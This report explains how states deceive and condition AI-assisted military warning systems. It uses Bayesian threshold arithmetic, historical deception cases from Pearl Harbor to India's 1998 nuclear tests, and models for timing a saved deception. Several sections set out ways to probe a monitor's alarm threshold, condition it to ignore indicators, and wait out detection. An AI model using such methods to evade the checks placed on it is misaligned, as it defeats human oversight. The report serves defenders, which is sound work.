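# How attackers adapt to and exploit AI warning systems

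## What AI warning systems do and why surprise attacks succeed

An AI warning system is software that analyzes many sources of information and alerts people to a possible attack or deception. Its users are mostly armed forces and intelligence services, which have long employed analysts to watch other states. They now want software to go through satellite images, intercepted messages, news and social media faster than people can. The software is also a new target for deception, because a state that plans an attack and knows its opponent uses such software can manipulate some of the information it analyzes.

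In this report, the attacker is the side that plans the hostile act and deceives the defender, who relies on the warning system. The party being watched may itself be an AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks on its own. The defender gets information through channels, such as satellite images, intercepts or human agents, and searches it for indicators. These are observable signs, such as a troop movement, that are more likely if an attack is being prepared.

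### How evidence becomes an alarm

Armies also move troops for exercises, for parades and to show strength to neighbouring countries, so an indicator such as troop movements doesn't prove by itself that an attack is coming. How much it should worry the defender depends on two numbers. The base rate is how often attacks happen overall. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is coming than if it is not.

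Take an invented border on which one month in every hundred ends in an attack. In odds, the base rate is 1 to 99. The defender watches for field hospitals, which go up in 60 percent of the months that end in an attack and in 3 percent of the months that do not. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 3, or 20. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is a multiplication:

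odds after the evidence = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio = (1 : 99) × 20 = 20 : 99

That is a probability of about 17 percent. Although the sign is twenty times as common before an attack as in a quiet month, the odds are still about five to one that no attack is coming. In a thousand months there are ten attacks, and hospitals go up before six of them. Hospitals also go up in about 30 of the 990 quiet months. So the defender sees hospitals go up about 36 times, and an attack follows in six of those cases.

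The alarm threshold is the estimated probability of attack at which the system raises an alert. With a threshold of 10 percent, this system raises an alert when it detects hospitals alone, which gives 30 false alarms in the thousand months and misses four attacks. With a threshold of 50 percent, it also needs a second sign, such as a call-up of reserves. If that sign has a likelihood ratio of 5, it brings the odds to 100 to 99, or just over 50 percent. But the two ratios can be multiplied only if the signs are independent of each other both when an attack is coming and when it isn't. A large exercise produces hospitals and reservists together, so the second sign then adds much less evidence than multiplying the ratios implies.

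The figure of 20 also depends on the attacker's habits, which the attacker can change. If the attacker starts putting up field hospitals in 30 percent of quiet months, the ratio falls to 2. Repeating a suspicious but harmless act until the defender treats it as normal is called conditioning. A system that still multiplies by 20 will then raise about 300 false alarms per thousand months instead of 30. The ratio also falls to 2 if the attacker leaves the quiet months alone but hides the hospitals so well that the defender sees them before only 6 percent of attacks. In both cases, a photograph of a field hospital now raises the probability of an attack only from 1 percent to 2 percent.

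### Strategic and tactical warning

A defender can know that an attack is likely (strategic warning) without knowing when or where it will come (tactical warning). Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, traces both, with an operational stage in between, in the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months ahead. Large numbers of Russian forces then moved from the central and western military districts towards the border. Field hospitals went up nearby on 19 February, days before the first bombardment, and Copple counts this as the tactical warning. The invasion still caught Germany and France off guard because they had refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

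Strategic warning is enough for slow measures such as buying weapons or strengthening an alliance. Calling up reserves disrupts a whole country, so governments want tactical warning first. The warning has to come before the decision deadline, the last moment when they can decide to respond and still have time for the response to work. Before the 1973 war, Israel counted on 48 hours of warning.

Copple complains that military planners base their plans on "unambiguous" warning and then confuse it with certainty. In one planning meeting Copple attended, officers argued for more than 90 minutes over what an unambiguous sign of war would be and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Copple wants plans to start from ambiguous warning. In the terms used above, that means accepting a threshold well short of certainty and the false alarms that come with it.

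### What the systems do today

Software now helps with several parts of this work. It fuses data, joining reports from different channels so that a ship that appears in both a satellite image and a radio intercept shows up as one ship on the analyst's screen. It detects anomalies, which are departures from what a place or an army normally does, and it forecasts conflict. It can also compare statements with each other and with other evidence and flag inconsistencies, such as when a ministry announces the end of an exercise but the units stay in the field.

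On forecasting, the place to start is Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They reviewed three years of literature and interviewed officials, academics and companies in both countries. Their finding, in April 2025, was that no AI system could predict geopolitical flashpoints consistently and with high accuracy. The models they looked at fall into types that trade detail against time:

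| What the model predicts | How far ahead | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A risk score for instability, usually for a whole country | Years; some vendors claim two | Often tells analysts what they know already |
| The outcome of an expected event, such as an election | Weeks to months | Needs rich, labelled data; sensitive to changes in the inputs |
| The place of an event, such as where troops will go next | Days to weeks, often a week or less | Covers small areas that already get close attention, such as the Taiwan Strait |

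The long-range models roughly provide strategic warning, and the short-range ones tactical warning. A model that rates Denmark stable and Niger unstable two years out, the report's own example, gives a policymaker no useful information. A model that locates troops a week ahead is more useful, but only if someone has already decided which stretch of coast to monitor. Balakrishnan and colleagues also distinguish these models from platforms that scan social media for outbreaks of violence, which mainly report what is happening now.

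Wars are hard to predict partly because they are rare and have been recorded unsystematically. Most datasets hold a few dozen data points, while researchers would like tens of thousands of conflicts and crises. Cyclones are easier to forecast because they are extensions of ordinary storms, which are common enough to provide plenty of data. Wars also depend on the decisions of individuals, who may be impulsive or opportunistic, and whose intentions are hard to read even with good secret intelligence. The report lists people with deceptive intentions among the things that are difficult to capture in training data at all. Models learn from labelled examples, and a completely successful deception may never be identified and labelled as one.

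AI models have improved a lot since April 2025, and the report itself predicted rapid change, so its verdict on accuracy may be out of date. The two obstacles are less likely to be, because neither is mainly a software problem. As signs of promise, the report cites the company Rhombus Power's reportedly accurate predictions of the invasion of Ukraine, and the US military's Raven Sentry, which made predictions of Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Successes like these, or the six in the invented border example, are hard to judge without knowing how many false alarms the same system raised.

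The report found that people still did most warning work and used AI tools for particular purposes, and it recommended that analysts treat a model's output as one more data point. Demand has grown since then. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) shows that the US military already uses AI in intelligence reporting. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a search for software that can cut through the confusion of missile defence. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which collects America's signals intelligence, wants help sifting its data, and that its cybersecurity chief expects jobs that take days or weeks to go much faster. The agencies describe what they want to buy and how much time they hope to save.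 Time saved is easy to measure, but it takes far longer to learn whether a system's alarms are right because there are so few real attacks to check them against.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise. The obstacles to preventing surprise all have a history much older than AI. The necessary data are often missing, corrupted or restricted by classification rules, and hostile AI systems can fake them. Even with good data, people can misread intelligence or distort it for political ends.

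### Why surprise attacks succeed

Scholars have argued for decades over why defenders fail to see attacks coming. Copple describes a scheme by Thomas Mahnken that treats warning as a chain of four steps: collectors must observe the enemy's action, analysts must interpret it correctly, decision-makers must act on that interpretation, and their action must help. The rival explanations disagree about which step usually fails, and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 can be used to support each explanation.

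Richard Betts and Michael Handel argue that surprise attacks succeed because of how people, and above all leaders, think. In their view, the signs are usually there, but analysts fit them to what they already believe, and policymakers may not believe a good warning when they get one. A year before Pearl Harbor, Rear Admiral Claude Bloch told the Navy's leadership that Japan would probably begin with an air strike on the base. On the morning of the attack, radar operators reported incoming aircraft, but the officer on duty took them for American bombers and told the operators to disregard them. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) gives another example, the 1968 Tet Offensive, in which American analysts saw the Communist build-up in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the holiday.

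Suspecting deception helps less than one would hope. In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the CIA by Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), Richards Heuer argues that even people who suspect deception keep favouring their first hypothesis and trust evidence because it is consistent, when they should ask whether it is complete.

If this is the main cause of surprise, AI could help the analyst. Software has no reputation to defend, and it can keep an unpopular hypothesis open for months. Balakrishnan and colleagues think generative AI is less prone to human biases. I would not rely heavily on that, if only because a model that has learned what is normal from past data also has built-in assumptions, and an attacker can study them.

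A better alert also does little if leaders will not act on it. If Betts and Handel are right about where warning fails, a defender can spend heavily on improving detection that already worked.

Other scholars blame organisation, because agencies hoard what they know and rules stop them from combining it. On 27 November 1941 the US Navy sent its commanders a war warning. The Army's commander in Hawaii knew of it, but his intelligence staff never received it because both services had orders to tell as few people as possible. The Navy also did not share the news that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers slowed information sharing between intelligence agencies and the police.

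This is the most hopeful diagnosis for AI, since data fusion is designed to join scattered fragments. But people put up many of these barriers on purpose, to protect their sources, and software does not remove them. Balakrishnan and colleagues also warn that inputs become harder to trace and validate as a system joins more datasets. A false report that would once have misled one office can then reach every office that uses the system.

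Ariel Levite doubts that the signs were there. He argues that people look back, pick out reports that merely resemble what later happened, and call them signals. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Japanese fleet kept radio silence, the Japanese navy changed its call signs, and shore stations sent false radio traffic. Edwin Layton, an American naval intelligence officer, assumed that the silent carriers were still in Japanese home waters. Levite contrasts this with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers had learned of the Japanese plan and the US Navy acted on what they found. Erik Dahl similarly argues that general warnings seldom prompt action, and that preventing attacks takes precise tactical intelligence that reaches leaders willing to use it.

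On this account, a defender short of money should buy sensors and recruit agents before buying a better model, because no model can find a plan in data that contains no trace of it. AI still helps by making new kinds of data usable, such as dating app data that can reveal where troops are. An attacker who learns this can tell the troops to leave their phones behind, or send the phones somewhere else.

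Pearl Harbor fits all of these explanations, so it can't be used to choose between them, and more than one can be true at once. Before the attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence had a Hamas attack plan but dismissed it as beyond the group's abilities. That was a failure of interpretation, though there may have been other failures too. An institution that runs a warning system would benefit from finding out which link in its own warning process is weakest before deciding what to use the software for.

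### Two kinds of deception

Langan Riekhof and Lin call denial and deception the easiest way to achieve surprise. Daniel and colleagues define deception as the deliberate misrepresentation of reality to gain a competitive advantage, which involves more than keeping secrets. The deceiver tries to shape the target's beliefs so that the target acts in ways that benefit the deceiver. Daniel and colleagues would judge a deception by that benefit, so a defender who believes a lie but doesn't act on it has not yet lost anything.

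Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig distinguish two variants of deception. The first, ambiguity-increasing deception, leaves the defender unsure which of several explanations is true. The lies have to be plausible and too serious to ignore. The defender then waits for more information, or spreads forces thinly to cover every possibility. Plan Bodyguard, which protected the Normandy landings of 1944, threatened invasions of Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans found some of these threats more believable than others, but together they helped keep troops in Norway and the Balkans that Germany needed in France. In Plan Barclay, before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British created uncertainty about timing by simulating preparations for landings elsewhere and then twice pretending to postpone them. US Army doctrine also uses the term, and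 the Federation of American Scientists lists delayed decisions and "operational paralysis" among the effects the Army expects.

Misleading deception makes the defender confident of one wrong explanation. Before invading the Soviet Union in June 1941, Germany could not hide its build-up on the border, so it passed the build-up off as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. It also exploited Stalin's belief that an ultimatum would come first. Stalin ended up, in the words of the deception scholar Barton Whaley, "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong."

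In practice the two kinds of deception overlap. A plan to mislead often only confuses the enemy, because prudent commanders seldom stake everything on one possibility. Fortitude South, the Allied effort to make Normandy look like a prelude to a larger landing at the Pas de Calais, held strong German forces near Calais for six weeks after D-Day. Daniel and Herbig still place it only about three-quarters of the way from confusion to pure misdirection, because the Germans had kept some forces along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg.

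A system's confidence scores give users some protection against ambiguity-increasing deception but none against well-executed misleading deception. Suppose a system assigns probabilities to four possible landing sites. Ambiguity-increasing deception pushes the four probabilities closer together, so the user can at least see that the prediction is uncertain. Misleading deception raises the probability of a wrong site to 90 percent, which looks to the user like a successful prediction.

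### Whaley's 232 engagements

Daniel and Herbig conclude from historical cases that deception almost always brings some advantage to those who try it. Whaley's data cover 232 military engagements from 1914 to 1973 and record whether the attacker used deception and whether the defender was surprised. In his data, deception and surprise tend to occur together.

Whaley's collection is a convenience sample of the cases he could find and document, not a random sample of all the operations of those years. This can badly distort the success rate. Suppose 200 attackers try deception. In 100 cases, the defender sees through it in time and prepares, and the attacker calls off the attack. The other 100 attackers go ahead, and 90 achieve surprise. A historian who collects battles will find a success rate of 90 percent, when the true rate is 45 percent. The 100 cancelled attacks are examples of the warning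 paradox, in which a correct warning prompts a response, the attacker gives up, and the warning then looks false.

Secrecy has the opposite effect, because some engagements recorded as surprise without deception may have involved a deception that nobody had yet admitted. In 1980, Daniel and Herbig noted that Britain and the United States had only just begun to declassify their wartime deception files. Even when deception accompanied surprise, it may not have caused it. A commander who takes the trouble to deceive probably also plans carefully and guards secrets well, and might have achieved surprise regardless.

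Whaley's cases are good evidence that deception is common in war and that competent defenders fall for it. They are much less useful for setting an alarm threshold, because they include only engagements that took place, most of them in wars already under way. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires data on the months when the same suspicious signs appeared and no attack followed.

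## Working out what an attacker can learn about the system

An attacker who knows which indicators set off alerts can hide them or make them useless by conditioning, while one who doesn't has to guess or do the extra work of hiding everything. Before relying on a warning system, its operators should therefore list what an attacker could know about it: which indicators it looks for, which channels feed it, and how the defender visibly reacts to an alert.

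### Making the list

Ordinary publications reveal the indicators that analysts look for. Armies publish their doctrine, and inquiries into past surprises explain which signs analysts caught and which they missed. Anyone planning an invasion today can read that field hospitals helped show that Russia was about to invade Ukraine in 2022. Agencies also tell the press and the software industry what they want AI to find.

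The system's information channels are often easier to work out. Satellites follow predictable orbits. If the system uses commercial satellite images and public social media posts, the attacker can get the same data and check how its own preparations look in it. Secret agents and broken codes are harder to discover, although a defender may reveal them by acting on the information they provide.

The defender's reactions are the hardest part of a warning system to hide, because aircraft take off, soldiers lose their leave and ambassadors deliver protests. An attacker can use these reactions to measure the alarm threshold. Suppose it can stage military exercises in sixteen sizes, and the defender visibly reacts only to those at or above a fixed size, including the largest. The attacker starts with the eighth size, tries the fourth if the defender reacts or the twelfth if not, and keeps halving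 the range. Four exercises are enough to find the smallest size that sets off an alert.

Each entry on the list should record how the attacker could have learned the fact, and which other channel would still work if the attacker exploited it. For example, an entry might say that the other side knows analysts count trucks at a certain depot in daylight, and that it learned this when a diplomat showed it the photograph. An entry such as "Our satellites may be compromised" is too vague to be useful.

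### Why deceivers need feedback

A deceiver who gets no response can't tell whether the defender believed a lie, ignored it or saw through it. In the Second World War the British had an unusually good way of finding out. MI5, Britain's security service, turned 120 German agents into double agents, who kept reporting to Germany under British control. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee coordinated what they sent. Masterman, who had chaired the committee, wrote an internal history in 1945 and later published it as *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972).

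A double agent in England would send a report to a German intelligence officer abroad, for instance in Madrid, who would pass it on to Berlin in cipher. British codebreakers read such messages. The National Archives' catalogue entry *Government Code and Cypher School* describes the surviving decrypts, labelled ISOS and ISK after the senior codebreakers Oliver Strachey and Dilly Knox. The British could tell from what Masterman calls secret sources that the reports reached Berlin, that Berlin believed them, and that hardly any rival reports carried as much weight. Norman Holmes Pearson, who worked in wartime counterespionage and wrote the foreword to Masterman's book, calls the enemy's reception of the messages "the test of any plan of deception."

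The British also had cruder feedback. The Germans paid about £85,000 to keep their supposed spies going, and the sum they offered an agent was a fair guide to how far they trusted him. Their questions also gave clues to their plans. An enemy who means to land in the south-west has little reason to keep asking about defences in the south-east, and when the Germans stopped asking about beach defences altogether, this suggested that they had given up their plans to invade. A modern warning system can reveal information in the same way. If the software automatically orders more commercial images of any place with a high risk score, an attacker who learns of the orders knows where the defender is suspicious.

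Uncertainty about what the Germans could check held the British back. For years they assumed that Germany had other spies in the country whose reports could expose the double agents, so they took elaborate precautions with every message and told fewer lies than they might have. They had some grounds for this assumption, since one double agent, codenamed Hittite, had instructions to order late breakfasts at the Regent Palace Hotel in London until a German contact approached him. The other spies turned out not to exist, and Masterman concluded that excessive caution had wasted opportunities. An attacker who merely suspects that a defender has another way to check may likewise tell fewer lies.

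The British also misjudged what would give an agent away. They once made blatant mistakes on purpose in running an agent, hoping the Germans would see that he was under British control and conclude that the better-run agents were genuine, but the Germans continued to trust him.

Masterman was writing about his own success, and he thought such luck would not happen again. Few attackers will be able to read the defender's internal messages, but sometimes the defender tells the attacker what it has seen.

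### India's nuclear tests

In late 1995, American analysts saw in satellite images that India was preparing a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) reports that the US ambassador, Frank Wisner, demanded that India stop. When Indian officials asked why Washington thought a test was coming, Wisner showed them the images, including the vehicles and equipment that had revealed the preparations. India suspended its preparations. On 11 May 1998, under a new Hindu nationalist government, it set off three nuclear devices at the same site, taking the United States completely by surprise.

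Clark describes how India had dealt with the American channels in the meantime:

| American channel | What India did |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | Worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its old parking places by dawn; hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants; dressed scientists as soldiers |
| Intercepted messages | Used code words on the test range, such as "Taj Mahal" for one shaft |
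| Human sources | Kept the decision from senior ministers; sent scientists in small groups, under false names and by roundabout routes |
| Diplomatic contacts | Told American officials that there would be no surprise tests |

Clark also describes a decoy more than a thousand miles away. India reportedly made preparations for a minor missile test there look like those for a longer-range missile, to draw the satellites away. This part of the story is doubtful. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official inquiry, gave it little credence when reporters asked him.

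Jeremiah had ten days to examine what had gone wrong. His report stayed secret, but he presented its main conclusions to the press, and *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) summarises them for the US Congress. American officials had assumed that Indian politicians would think as they did and would not pay the economic price of a test. The agencies coordinated their collection poorly and collected far more images than their analysts could examine. Jeremiah wanted them to bring in outside experts and people who would argue for unpopular hypotheses. Before the tests, one analyst had regularly covered the subject. When the inquiry put ten analysts on the old evidence for about five days, they could piece together signs that something might be going on.

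It's hard to say how much the 1995 photographs helped India. Clark thinks they gave India an excellent understanding of what the analysts looked for. Best says only that the protest may have given India some insight, and Jeremiah thought the disclosure had probably done a little harm. The Americans were checking Pokhran regularly but not constantly, so cruder concealment might have worked too. They had also discounted a public warning in the governing party's election manifesto, which promised to exercise the option to "induct" nuclear weapons.

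Wisner's protest may still have been worthwhile, since many observers credit it with stopping the earlier test. But after such a disclosure, the defender can no longer be reassured by a photograph that shows no activity at the site. Clark advises analysts to treat any channel that the opponent knows in detail as a possible route for deception. He also advises them to look for evidence of the opposite whenever a government denies that it plans something, but this is harder to apply because governments with nothing to hide issue the same denials. A denial by itself therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

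### Why attackers save their best deceptions

A deception that depends on knowing the defender's methods is hard to repeat, because the defender investigates afterwards and changes those methods. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Axelrod (1979) treats this as a general problem for anyone with a means of surprise, such as a double agent, a broken code or a new weapon. Using it risks revealing it, so the owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important event. In Axelrod's model, the best policy is to wait until the stakes pass a certain level.

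The British faced this choice with their double agents. A naval officer would want to use an agent at once if it might save a ship, while the agent's handlers wanted to keep building up his reputation. Waiting was also risky, because by early 1944 German officials were trying to defect to Britain, and the Germans would have expected any defector to betray their spies there. If those spies had then carried on undisturbed, the Germans would have known that the British controlled them. Masterman thought a few more months of waiting would have ended the whole double-agent system.

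A small example shows how patient an attacker should be. Suppose the attacker has one deception that will work only once. Each month brings an opportunity to use it, with a stake drawn at random between 0 and 1, every value being equally likely. The attacker knows this month's stake but not the later ones. Waiting a month reduces the deception's value to a fraction d of what it was, because the defender may discover it in the meantime and because later gains count for less. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) extends the original model to computer attacks and treats these two effects separately. Multiplying its discount rate by the chance that an unused weapon survives gives d.

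Let V be the value of waiting. Next month's stake will be below V with probability V, and then the attacker waits again, which is worth V. With probability 1 − V the stake will be above V. The attacker then uses the deception and gains (1 + V)/2 on average. Together these come to V² + (1 − V)(1 + V)/2, which simplifies to (1 + V²)/2. That value is a month away, so it has to be multiplied by d:

V = d(1 + V²)/2

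The attacker acts only when the current stake is above V. Solving the equation gives V = (1 − √(1 − d²))/d, and the results for four values of d are:

| d | Stake the attacker waits for (V) | Average number of months until such a stake | Chance that ten months pass without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.4 | Almost none |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 7.6 | 24% |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | 23 | 64% |

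Suppose a defender thinks there is an even chance that a very patient attacker, with d at 0.999, has a working deception in reserve. Ten months pass without the attacker using one. This was certain if the attacker had no deception, and had a 64 percent chance if the attacker was waiting. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.64, which lowers the probability of a hidden deception from 50 percent to 39 percent. But if nothing important was at stake in those ten months, and the defender knows this, then an attacker with a deception would have waited anyway, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50 percent.

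A good record in quiet times is therefore weak evidence that a warning system will work in a crisis, even if the system caught many small deceptions. An attacker can use lesser tricks when little is at stake and save its best one. Real stakes also favour waiting more than the example does, because the largest events in international politics matter far more than typical ones. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. If its faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, it makes sense to hold out for a higher roll. Axelrod concludes that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. He adds that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise.

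A deception can sometimes survive being used, though the example assumes it can't. The British expected the Normandy deception to expose their double agents, but Masterman reports that it compromised none of them and that the Germans thought more highly of the leading ones afterwards. Axelrod and Iliev allow for this with "stealth", the chance that a weapon survives being used. In one of their calculations with an ordinary die, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, so the attacker should use the weapon every time. A defender who never discovers deceptions after the fact may face an attacker of this kind, in which case the defender's good record means even less.

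The model also treats the stakes as outside the attacker's control, although a state planning a war chooses the date itself. It leaves out what the attacker loses if the deception fails, and it assumes the attacker already knows the deception works. In practice an attacker may want to test it on something small first, which gives the defender a chance to notice. Long quiet periods can also make waiting less attractive. Axelrod notes that if a secret has a fixed chance of leaking each year, its owner has reason to use it in peacetime, for instance to influence what the other side spends on defence.

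Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to several real computer attacks, including Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have found and fixed, and the stakes were high. The model therefore predicts early use, which matches what happened. But they estimated the stakes and the risk of discovery after the event, when it is easy to find values that fit.

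### Secrecy, varied reactions and random checks

Secrecy makes sense for indicators and channels that the attacker hasn't yet discovered, but it has drawbacks. Outsiders can't find faults in a system they know nothing about, and a government that never reveals its evidence will struggle to persuade anyone to act on it. Secrets also leak. Cryptographers design ciphers assuming that the enemy knows the method and lacks only the key. Designers of a warning system can likewise assume that the attacker knows the general design, and protect the details that change, such as where the next satellite will look.

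Changing the indicators and the software regularly can also make a stored deception obsolete. In the example above, if such changes cut d from 0.99 to 0.9, the attacker acts at a stake of 0.63 instead of 0.87. It then uses its deception sooner and on something less important, and the defender learns from it. Waiting for someone to find the weakness by chance is much less promising. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that, over three years, other researchers independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the hundreds of security flaws found in two web browsers.

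Varying the visible reactions makes it harder for an attacker to measure the alarm threshold. Suppose the defender sends up extra aircraft after 90 percent of alerts and on 10 percent of ordinary days. The aircraft are then nine times as likely to fly after an alert as on an ordinary day, which helps an attacker tell whether it has set one off. If the defender adds unannounced drills until the aircraft fly on 45 percent of ordinary days, they are only twice as likely to fly after an alert. Drills cost money and can alarm the neighbours, but they are safer than creating uncertainty by ignoring some real alerts, which could be disastrous.

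Random checks work differently, because they change what the attacker can expect to gain. The defender could choose some of the reports that the software rated harmless and have people verify them through a separate channel, or photograph a site at times that follow no schedule. Game theorists study this as an inspection game. Say a deception gains the attacker 10 if nobody checks and costs it 40 if a check exposes it. With a probability p of a check, the attacker expects:

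10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p

The attacker's expected gain from deception is zero when p, the chance that a report is checked, is 0.2. Above that, deception loses on average, so the defender can deter it while leaving nearly 80 percent of the reports unchecked. For this to work, the attacker must know that the checks happen but not which reports they will cover.

The 20 percent figure holds only if every check exposes the deception. If only half do, the defender needs a 40 percent chance of a check. Photographs that no analyst examines don't count as checks, which was part of the American problem in 1998. Success also makes the checks look wasteful, a problem related to the warning paradox. After they find nothing for a few years, someone will propose cutting them to save money, and if the rate drops below 20 percent, deception becomes worthwhile again.

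The required rate also depends on the stakes. If the attacker gains 1,000 from a successful surprise and still loses 40 if exposed, the chance of a check has to be about 96 percent. Random checks can thus discourage routine deception with modest effort, but they are unlikely to deter an attacker who has saved a deception for the start of a war.

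## Setting the alarm threshold when an attacker can cause false alarms

Random checks can deter an attacker from trying to get false reports past a warning system, but an attacker can condition the defender to ignore warnings without using false reports. It can repeatedly stage exercises with real troops that it wants the defender to see. After enough exercises, the defender has to choose between continuing to respond to false alarms and ignoring a sign that may one day be genuine.

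### The rule for raising an alert

A false alarm costs money, disrupts the country and may frighten a neighbour into arming. A miss costs whatever extra damage an attack does because nobody was ready for it. An alert is worth raising when

probability of attack × cost of a miss > probability of no attack × cost of a false alarm

With the probabilities written as odds, Bayes' rule turns this into:

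raise the alert if likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × odds against attack

The odds against attack are the odds before the evidence came in. Take another invented border, where one week in a hundred brings an attack and a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. The odds against attack are 99 to 1, so the evidence justifies an alarm only if its likelihood ratio is above 99/20, or about 5. This is equivalent to raising the alarm when the probability of attack, given the evidence, is above 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent.

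A defender who follows this rule should expect most alerts to be false. Officials who want most alerts to be correct are treating a false alarm as if it were as harmful as a miss.

### How exercises make an indicator worthless

Suppose the defender on this border watches an indicator that appears in 90 percent of attack preparations and 5 percent of quiet weeks. Its likelihood ratio is 18, so seeing it raises the probability of attack from 1 percent to about 15 percent, well above the threshold. The other side then begins to stage exercises, which make the indicator appear in 45 percent of quiet weeks. The table gives the results over 10,000 weeks with 100 attacks, counting the loss from one false alarm as 1.

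| | Before the exercises | With the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet weeks with the indicator | 495 | 4,455 |
| Likelihood ratio | 18 | 2 |
| Probability of attack when the indicator appears | 15% | 2% |
| Total cost of an alert every time it appears | 695 | 4,655 |
| Total cost of ignoring it | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Once the exercises are under way, the defender minimizes its losses by ignoring the indicator. Conditioning works even on a defender who calculates perfectly, although people often describe it as a psychological trick, like the story of the boy who cried wolf. This defender's losses rise from 695 to 2,000, and training analysts to resist bias won't reverse the increase, because the defender is making no error.

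If a defender considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio drops to about 1, so a ratio of 2 is still enough for an alert. The defender then keeps responding to thousands of false alarms. The attacker can exhaust the defender's soldiers and budget this way, even though it doesn't achieve surprise.

### What a retrained model learns

Many AI systems are retrained regularly on recent data to keep up with changes. Suppose this one learns from the past 52 weeks. After 18 weeks of exercises, the indicator has appeared in about 19 percent of the quiet weeks in its data. The estimated ratio falls below 5, and the alerts stop. An attacker who knows the retraining schedule can work out how long the exercises have to last.

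The model has correctly learned that the indicator has become common in quiet weeks. But it is a mistake to treat exercises like rain, whose frequency doesn't depend on the forecast, because an opponent chose to hold these exercises and can replace one with an attack.

A designer who takes this into account can also use the increase in exercises as evidence. Suppose states that are about to attack are four times as likely to have recently increased their exercises as states that aren't. The increase then raises the odds of an attack from 1:99 to 4:99. This week's indicator, with its likelihood ratio of 2, doubles them to 8:99, a probability of about 7.5 percent, and the system raises an alert again.

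The figure of four is the weak point, because it has to come from a small number of past wars or from somebody's judgement. An opponent that learned how the system worked could also step up its exercises just to keep the defender on alert. Still, a rough estimate of the opponent's reasons is better than the assumption built into an ordinary retrained model, that the opponent has none.

### Jamming before the Channel breakout

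On the night of 11 February 1942, the German battlecruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* left Brest, in occupied France, and headed home through the English Channel. They would have to pass British coastal radar in daylight. The Germans could jam the radar with radio noise, but a sudden burst of noise would have warned the British. Byford's *‘Executive Fuller!’* describes how General Martini, the German air force's head of communications, raised the jamming gradually over two weeks so that British operators got used to it. Watch officers who thought the noise suspicious earned a reputation as "scaremongers".

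According to *Coastal Warfare*, a chapter of a British naval history of the war, the jamming began at about 9:20 the following morning. Because it had come and gone for weeks, nobody thought it significant until it became continuous an hour later. The radar also showed German aircraft north of Le Havre, but these too were a common sight. The 450 sorties the Germans had flown in the previous three weeks to rehearse the operation may have helped make them familiar.

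It is less clear how far the Germans planned the conditioning. *»Unternehmen Cerberus«*, a compilation of German planning papers, quotes a naval command as writing on 5 February that the British recognised every use of jamming at once. The navy wanted the jamming to start abruptly when the ships were off Fécamp, on the Normandy coast, and the air force agreed to this for the Dover Straits. These papers deal with the day of the breakout, so they don't rule out a campaign of lighter jamming beforehand. Whatever the reason for the earlier noise, it had become normal on ordinary mornings, so the British operators could no longer infer much from it.

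The conditioning delayed the British by about an hour. Other, unrelated failures did more harm. Radar failed on two patrol aircraft during the night. The acting head of Bomber Command had withdrawn 200 of the 300 bombers reserved for the operation without telling the navy. The Admiralty had predicted a dash up the Channel but expected it in darkness. The hour might still have mattered, because the *Scharnhorst* hit a mine at 14:31 and stopped, and Byford thinks some of the bombers might have found it there if they had attacked an hour earlier.

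One radar near Dover, a newer type, tracked the ships clearly, but its operators took them for rescue aircraft. The RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022) tells how Igoe, a controller at Biggin Hill, noticed that the plots were moving at 25 knots, too fast for a freight convoy and far too slow for aircraft, and sent two Spitfires to look. Speed was still a useful indicator after jamming had stopped being one, because the Germans needed to get through quickly and couldn't disguise their speed without slowing down.

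### Eight aircraft over Berlin

An attacker can also provoke an alarm to send the defender's forces to the wrong place. On the night of 17 August 1943, the RAF sent nearly 600 bombers against the German rocket research station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. Eight fast, light Mosquito bombers raided Berlin as a diversion. According to Memorial Flight Club's *The Peenemunde Raid*, German night fighters reached Peenemünde in force only in time for the third wave, after realising that the Berlin raid was a "spoof".

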